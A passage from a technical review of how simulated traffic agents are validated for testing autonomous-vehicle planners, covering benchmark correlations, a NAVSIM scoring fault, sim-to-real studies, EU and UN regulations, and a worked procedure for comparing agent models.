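A cleaner test would be to build planners and agents from the same two designs, train each one separately on each half of the data, and run every planner with every set of agents. If planners consistently did better with agents that shared their design or training data, the size of that advantage would measure the bias.

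### Disagreeing with log replay

Chang and colleagues used planner rankings to argue that their SPACeR agents, trained by self-play, are better than CAT-K for testing planners, although CAT-K has the higher realism score (0.766 against 0.741). They tested 38 planners: 18 trained by self-play (22 according to the paper's appendix), ten that choose among smooth candidate paths, and ten versions of IDM. They computed each planner's PDM score with log replay, with CAT-K and with SPACeR, and then calculated the correlations between the three sets of scores.

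SPACeR's results correlated less with log replay than CAT-K's did, on every part of the score. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of realism, because replayed cars can't react, so agents that do react should give different results.

The premise is right but the conclusion doesn't follow. Agents that swerved at random would also agree poorly with log replay. What matters is the correlation with results on real roads, and nobody has measured that. If log replay has a correlation of $a$ with the road and a simulator has a correlation of $b$ with log replay, the simulator's own correlation with the road can lie anywhere in the range

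$$ab\pm\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

Suppose $a=0.6$. A simulator with $b=0.9$ could then have a correlation with the road anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89, and one with $b=0.7$ could have a correlation anywhere from −0.15 to 0.99. The simulator that agrees less with log replay could therefore match the road better than the other, or much worse.

The choice of planners also complicates the comparison. The self-play planners trained in the same simulator as the SPACeR agents and have a similar network, so nearly half of the planners resemble one of the two sets of agents being compared. Some of the self-play planners were rewarded for colliding or leaving the road. Such planners help show whether a test can detect terrible driving, but developers rarely need to choose between them.

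Chang and colleagues' videos are more direct evidence. They show SPACeR agents avoiding collisions when they reasonably can, while CAT-K agents sometimes cause collisions that a driver would have avoided. A tester could measure this by working out who caused each crash. The claim would be supported if SPACeR's results differ from log replay's mainly because crashes caused by replayed cars have disappeared. If crashes caused by the planners have disappeared as well, the agents may be getting out of the way of planners that drive badly.

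### Planners that ignore everyone else

A planner that can't see other road users should do badly in any test of driving in traffic. In the 2024 version of NAVSIM, a network that received only the ego vehicle's motion and a direction to follow scored 65.6, compared with about 84 for planners with cameras and 94.8 for the recorded human drive.

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, repeated this check on version 2.2 in August 2026. One of their blind planners drives straight ahead as if the road were empty, and the other follows the route on the map. These are the scores on 12,146 test scenes:

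| Planner | Sees other road users | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | No | 79.6 |
| Follows the route | No | 79.2 |
| Recorded human drive | Replay | 74.0 |
| DiffusionDrive (learned) | Yes | 73.7 |
| PDM-Closed | Yes | 67.1 |

The straight-ahead planner also beat the human drive with log replay, so the traffic wasn't the cause. Wei and colleagues traced the problem to the scoring program, which calculates speeds from a plan's positions before simulating it. With some versions of the underlying software, this calculation produces large errors. In one example it gave a starting speed of −491 m/s instead of about 12.5 m/s. Simulated vehicles ended up kilometres from the road.

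Almost every plan should then have scored zero. But NAVSIM has a forgiveness rule to allow for errors in the recordings. If the recorded human drive fails a check, such as staying on the road, the planner automatically passes that check. The same faulty calculation made the human drive fail almost everywhere, so nearly every planner passed. The collision check still applied, but a vehicle misplaced by kilometres rarely hits anyone.

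With different software versions and the same scoring code, the straight-ahead planner's score dropped to 12.5 on a set of 450 scenes, while the human drive scored 98.8 and PDM-Closed scored 87.6. Wei and colleagues established the fault for one configuration, but published papers rarely list the relevant software versions, so it isn't clear how many results it affected.

The repaired scores for the full test set again depend on the traffic. PDM-Closed beat DiffusionDrive with IDM cars (86.2 to 85.3), but DiffusionDrive won with log replay (92.3 to 86.1). The human drive also scored higher with replay (98.0 against 88.9). The same happens in nuPlan, where log replay helps the recorded human and the planners that imitate people.

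Any comparison of traffic models should include a blind planner, which gets no information about other road users. If it beats planners that do get this information, the scoring or the scenes are flawed, or the simulated agents are getting out of its way.

### Comparing simulated results with real roads

No published study appears to have tested several planners with different kinds of simulated traffic and checked which kind best predicts the planners' ranking or failure rates on public roads. Existing evidence covers parts of this question.

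Many studies compare one simulated test with another. *NAVSIM* compared 151 planners and found that the PDM score predicted nuPlan's closed-loop scores better than distance from the log did. The correlation changed little when IDM cars replaced log replay in nuPlan. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes a similar comparison for a later version of NAVSIM. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) found that five planners ranked in the same order on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, another simulated benchmark. Such agreement shows that a result doesn't depend on one benchmark's details, but two simulators can share the same faults.

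*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the missing study. The researchers, who work at the autonomous vehicle company Motional, tested their own planner and several rivals in more than 7,000 simulated scenes and on more than 500 miles (800 km) of driving around Las Vegas. They report that their planner gave the best overall balance of safety, progress and comfort. But the nuPlan simulations used log replay, so they can't show whether reactive agents would have predicted the road results better. The planners also controlled only speed, along a fixed path. 800 km is far too little to compare crash rates, because even at San Francisco's high rate, human drivers would average only 0.03 crashes over that distance.

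*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched each of 138 real drives through junctions and 75 round bends, all using the same driving software, with simulations of the same scene. Simulated and real values had correlations above 0.9 for the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the lane's centre. Because of this correlation, researchers can use a large set of extra simulations to check whether the scenes in the real sample were unusually easy or hard, and correct the estimate from the real drives accordingly. For the distance to the nearest vehicle at junctions, 138 real drives plus simulation gave the same precision as 807 real drives alone.

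This is useful for estimating how one planner performs, but a correlation across scenes doesn't show that a simulator can compare planners. Suppose planner A passes the nearest vehicle at 2, 6, 12 and 20 m in four real scenes, and planner B passes 1 m closer in each. A simulator that gives 2, 6, 12 and 20 m for both correlates perfectly with each planner's real results but shows no difference between the planners. Luo and colleagues also studied average behaviour, not rare failures.

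Simulated results may not carry over to real driving. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared error measures computed from recorded data with success in real driving, and notes that simulations leave out features such as potholes and brick surfaces that matter a great deal on the road. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested whether simulated camera images change a planner's decisions, and found that the planner made the same stop-or-go choice as with real images in 99.0% of frames. The other road users followed their recorded paths, so this result is evidence that the images are realistic, but not that simulated road users behave realistically.

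One of the few direct comparisons of simulated and real rankings comes from indoor robots. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers ran nine navigation programs on a robot in a laboratory and in a simulation built from a scan of that laboratory. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, and nine of the 36 pairs of programs were ranked in the opposite order. After the researchers adjusted the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. The experiment had no traffic, so the result can't be carried over to simulated drivers, but it shows how misleading a simulator can be when its rankings haven't been checked against real ones.

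A similar study on the road would need more than a handful of planners. With five, a simulator that ranked them at random would have about a 4% chance of reaching a rank correlation of 0.9 or more, because 5 of the 120 possible orders do. The study would also need to run each planner with several kinds of traffic and count events common enough to measure, such as hard braking or a safety driver taking over.

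## Arguing from realism evidence to trust in a simulated test

A developer who relies on a simulated test usually has an argument like this in mind:

1. The simulated agents match recorded traffic.
2. They therefore respond to the planner as people would.
3. The planner's failure rate in simulation is therefore close to its failure rate on the road.

Comparisons with logs, such as the Waymo realism score, are evidence for the first step only if the scenes and road users compared resemble those in the planned test.

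The second step doesn't follow from the first, as the two simulated followers with identical scores showed. The second step needs separate evidence of counterfactual validity, from tests that take the ego vehicle off its recorded path. Rahmani and colleagues note that earlier surveys did not address this kind of validity, or whether simulations stay stable over long runs.

The third step can fail even if the agents behave perfectly. Suppose a planner fails in 1% of left turns and 0.1% of other scenes. If left turns make up half of the test scenes but only a tenth of real ones, its failure rate is 0.55% in simulation and 0.19% in real driving. The tester therefore has to match the real mix of scenes or reweight the results. The rest of the simulator, including its vehicle physics and its rules for counting failures, also has to be right.

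### How Waymo justifies simulated agents

Montali and colleagues at Waymo describe safety validation as one of the most promising uses of simulation. They have in mind Monte Carlo trials, in which a developer runs the planner many times among agents that vary at random and counts the failures. For this, they require agents to match human behaviour and respond to anything the autonomous vehicle does.

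Their score is evidence only for the first step of the argument. The challenge's rules on closed-loop simulation and a separate ego model are necessary for the second step, but don't establish it.

Montali and colleagues also simulate the positions and headings that a perception system produces, not camera images or laser scans, and they treat that system as fixed. This kind of test therefore wouldn't reveal that a car would hit a pedestrian because its cameras missed her. Their paper presents a public research competition, so it shouldn't be read as Waymo's case for releasing its own software.

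### What European rules require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles on fixed routes. A manufacturer can use simulation as evidence, but the approval authority must also carry out or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on the road.

A manufacturer that does use simulation has to show that its *toolchain*, the set of simulation programs it uses, is credible. Several of the requirements apply to simulated agents, though the regulation doesn't single them out. The manufacturer must:

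- state the objective of the test, and justify why the remaining gap between simulated and real results is acceptable for that objective
- show that the data used for validation cover whatever the toolchain is meant to simulate
- measure how much the results of random models vary, and be able to repeat any run exactly
- estimate the uncertainty that comes from its modelling assumptions, for example by comparing different modelling approaches where possible
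- add safety margins if the uncertainty in the results calls for them.

None of these specifically tests agent behaviour. The regulation mentions "road user interaction" only as an example of something a manufacturer may validate, and gives no measure or pass mark for it. It allows both closed-loop and open-loop testing, and counts log replay as open-loop.

An authority could still demand evidence about agents under the general requirements. The same regulation calls for tests to confirm that the vehicle shows reasonable cooperative behaviour, for example when merging in dense traffic. A simulation can't test cooperation if the other cars are replaying a log, so a manufacturer using one for this would have to justify the claim that its simulated drivers make room, or refuse to, as people do.

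The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026. It added requirements for automated valet parking and left the section on toolchains unchanged.

Guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research service, explains why there are no general pass marks. Simulations differ so much that setting meaningful measures and thresholds for every combination is "practically impossible". The guidance also warns that validation against real data isn't enough alone, because such data are hard to obtain and cover a limited range of conditions. It recommends also looking at how the manufacturer manages the software, where its data came from and how experienced its staff are.

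How closely an authority should examine a toolchain depends on what the manufacturer uses it for. The JRC describes four levels:

| Level | Use of the simulation |
|---|---|
| De-risking | Learning about the system, with no credit towards approval |
| Critical point analysis | Exploring its behaviour and choosing which cases to test physically |
| Partial credit | Replacing some physical tests |
| Full credit | Replacing physical tests |

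Two other factors in the guidance are how much harm a wrong result could do and how much other evidence exists. A simulation has the most influence when there is no data from the real vehicle, a similar vehicle or another simulation. A simulated crash rate for a planner that has never been on the road would be an extreme case, because people could die if the rate were wrong, and there would be nothing to check it against.

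### The new UN rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries belong to different treaties. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

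Regulation No. 185 takes effect in January 2027, according to *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by Foretellix, a company that sells validation software. It will apply in all the countries that belong to the relevant treaty except those that object or opt out, according to the United Nations' official notification (2026). For the global technical regulation, however, each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of it, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator.

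Manufacturers must combine virtual, track and road testing and present a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The draft relied on this kind of safety assurance instead of explicit performance metrics, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* lists more specific duties in the draft, which would require manufacturers to document a simulation's scope, assumptions and uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results. London works for a company that sells simulation software, so he has an interest in stressing these duties.

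The summary of the global regulation mentions no separate test of simulated road users, but it is too short to rule one out. Any such test would also need agreed ways of judging the results, and these are still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says a draft guidance document was due for restructuring before a UN meeting in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a UN workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones left credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins unresolved.

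A June 2026 proposal to amend the global regulation would have required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This could matter a great deal for agents, because an assessor who read an entry such as "oncoming drivers never slow down to let the ego vehicle turn" would know which results to distrust. The assessor may depend on the same toolchain, since GlobalAutoRegs also records that in April the European Commission proposed an explanation of the draft under which the tests that confirm a manufacturer's safety claims could be virtual, provided they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

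Consumer safety ratings also use simulation. Euro NCAP's *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* requires simulated targets to have the same dimensions as the physical targets. This requirement is reasonable when a target follows a prescribed path, because the test design sets its behaviour, but it would be far too little for a test in which driver models control the other cars.

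### How much realism each use needs

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* notes that whether a model of human behaviour is acceptable depends heavily on its use. Developers mostly use simulated traffic to find faults, rank planners or estimate a crash rate, and an agent model can be good enough for one of these but not for another.

Finding faults requires the least realism. Suppose simulated drivers run red lights 100 times as often as people do, and a planner hits one of them although it had plenty of time to stop. The planner has a real fault, even though the simulation exaggerates how often the situation arises. An engineer only has to check that a person could have driven that way and that a competent planner would have avoided the crash. But a test that finds no faults is weak evidence that the planner has none, because the agents may have behaved too cautiously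 to expose any.

A developer may want different agents for different kinds of tests. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* distinguishes agents for stress tests, which should reliably create realistic near-collisions, from nominal agents, which should reproduce ordinary driving. Stress-test agents would waste simulation time if they drove normally most of the time, while nominal agents that kept causing near-collisions would make a planner look worse than it is.

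If the agents make every planner crash twice as often as it would on the road, the test still ranks the planners correctly. But errors that favour one planner can change the ranking. For example, if oncoming drivers always give way, a planner that turns into short gaps benefits more than one that waits. The agents therefore have to respond realistically to the manoeuvres in which the planners differ, but can be less accurate elsewhere.

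Estimating a crash rate requires almost everything in the simulation to be right, including how often people make rare mistakes and how often dangerous situations arise. Existing agents crash among themselves at very different rates. Those in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* crash about once every 10 km, while the paper puts the rate for Gigaflow, a much larger self-play system, at one crash per 100,000 to 1,000,000 km. That range includes the rate for American drivers, but, as with NeuralNDE, a realistic overall crash rate doesn't show how the agents would react to a planner.

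These uses fit the JRC's levels fairly well. Looking for faults before choosing physical tests belongs at the first or second level, and replacing road testing with a simulated crash rate belongs at the fourth. Ranking could be at any level. Comparing two prototypes in the office carries little risk, but the same comparison needs much better evidence if it decides which software goes on the road.

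### Repeating the test with different agents

A tester can find out how much a conclusion depends on the agents by repeating the test with several agent models. The European rules suggest comparing modelling approaches but don't explain how, so here is one procedure:

1. **State the decision.** "Replace planner A with planner B if B has fewer collisions at city junctions" is specific enough. "Check that B is safe" isn't.

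2. **Name the behaviours that the decision depends on.** Work out how the planners drive differently and who has to react. If B turns left into shorter gaps than A, the result depends on what oncoming drivers do when someone turns in front of them.

3. **Set acceptance limits before running the test.** One limit should apply to the agents. For example, the share of oncoming drivers who ease off must be within ten percentage points of the human share. Another should apply to the decision, such as requiring B to win by more than the sampling error with every agent model that passes. A tester who sets limits afterwards can easily find a reason to reject whichever model gave the unwelcome answer.

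4. **Run both planners with each agent model.** Keep the scenes, planners and scoring program the same. Choose agent models built in different ways, such as one trained by imitation and one by self-play. Two versions of the same network may agree only because they have the same fault.

5. **Report the result for each agent model.** Give the difference between the planners every time, with its error bar. An average would hide a reversal.

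The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a tester skips the limit on agent behaviour and accepts two agent models because their Waymo realism scores are high and almost equal. Each planner drives through the same 40,000 independent scenes once with each model:

| Illustrative result | Agent model 1 | Agent model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo realism score | 0.785 | 0.784 |
| Planner A's collision rate | 2.4% | 1.9% |
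| Planner B's collision rate | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| B's advantage, in percentage points | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 95% interval for B's advantage | 0.4 to 0.8 | −0.5 to −0.1 |

With model 1, B beats A by 0.6 points. With model 2, A beats B by 0.3 points, a shift of 0.9. A tester who had used only model 1 would have reported a clear win for B. The error bar covers only chance variation between runs, so it would not have reflected the difference between models. Using 4 million scenes would shrink the intervals to about ±0.02 points, but the winner would still depend on the model.

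The realism scores, which differ by only 0.001, can't settle the matter either. Averaging the two results would give B an advantage of 0.15 points, but only by assuming that both models are equally close to the truth. If a share $w$ of real encounters go as they do with model 1 and the rest go as they do with model 2, B's advantage is

$$0.6w-0.3(1-w)=0.9w-0.3.$$

B is therefore safer only if $w$ is more than a third. Nothing measured so far gives the value of $w$, so it is not yet known whether B is safer.

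### Finding the evidence that would decide it

The next step is to find out where the two agent models disagree. Suppose the tester sorts the collisions by manoeuvre and finds that the whole shift comes from left turns:

| B's advantage, in percentage points (illustrative) | Agent model 1 | Agent model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left turns | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | 0.6 | −0.3 |

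Recordings of these runs show that B often turns into short gaps. When it does, 60% of model 1's oncoming drivers ease off, compared with 15% of model 2's. If B's advantage changes linearly with this share, the break-even point is a third of the way from 15% to 60%, which is 30%. The tester can then check in real traffic whether more than 30% of human drivers ease off when someone turns in front of them like this.

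Suppose the logs contain 400 similar turns, and the oncoming driver eased off in 88 of them, or 22%. The 95% interval is about 18% to 26%, entirely below the break-even point. This favours planner A by an estimated 0.16 points. With only 50 such turns, the interval would extend about 11 points either side of 22%, and the comparison would still be undecided.

The limit proposed in step 3 would have exposed the problem at the start. Model 2 is 7 points from the human share and passes, while model 1 is 38 points away and fails. Model 1's high realism score doesn't make up for this, because few recorded scenes contain a turn into such a short gap.

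Two assumptions still need checking. B's advantage may not change linearly between the two models, so the tester should adjust one model until 22% of oncoming drivers ease off, then rerun both planners. The drivers in the logs were reacting to human drivers, who may creep forward or make eye contact before they turn, so people might respond differently to planner B.

A driving-simulator experiment in which people meet planner B could test the second assumption without putting anyone at risk. For 40 turns into short gaps, each with a different participant, model 1 predicts that about 24 drivers would ease off, and model 2 predicts about 6. An experiment of this size could show which model is badly wrong, but it would take more participants to tell whether the true share is above or below 30%.
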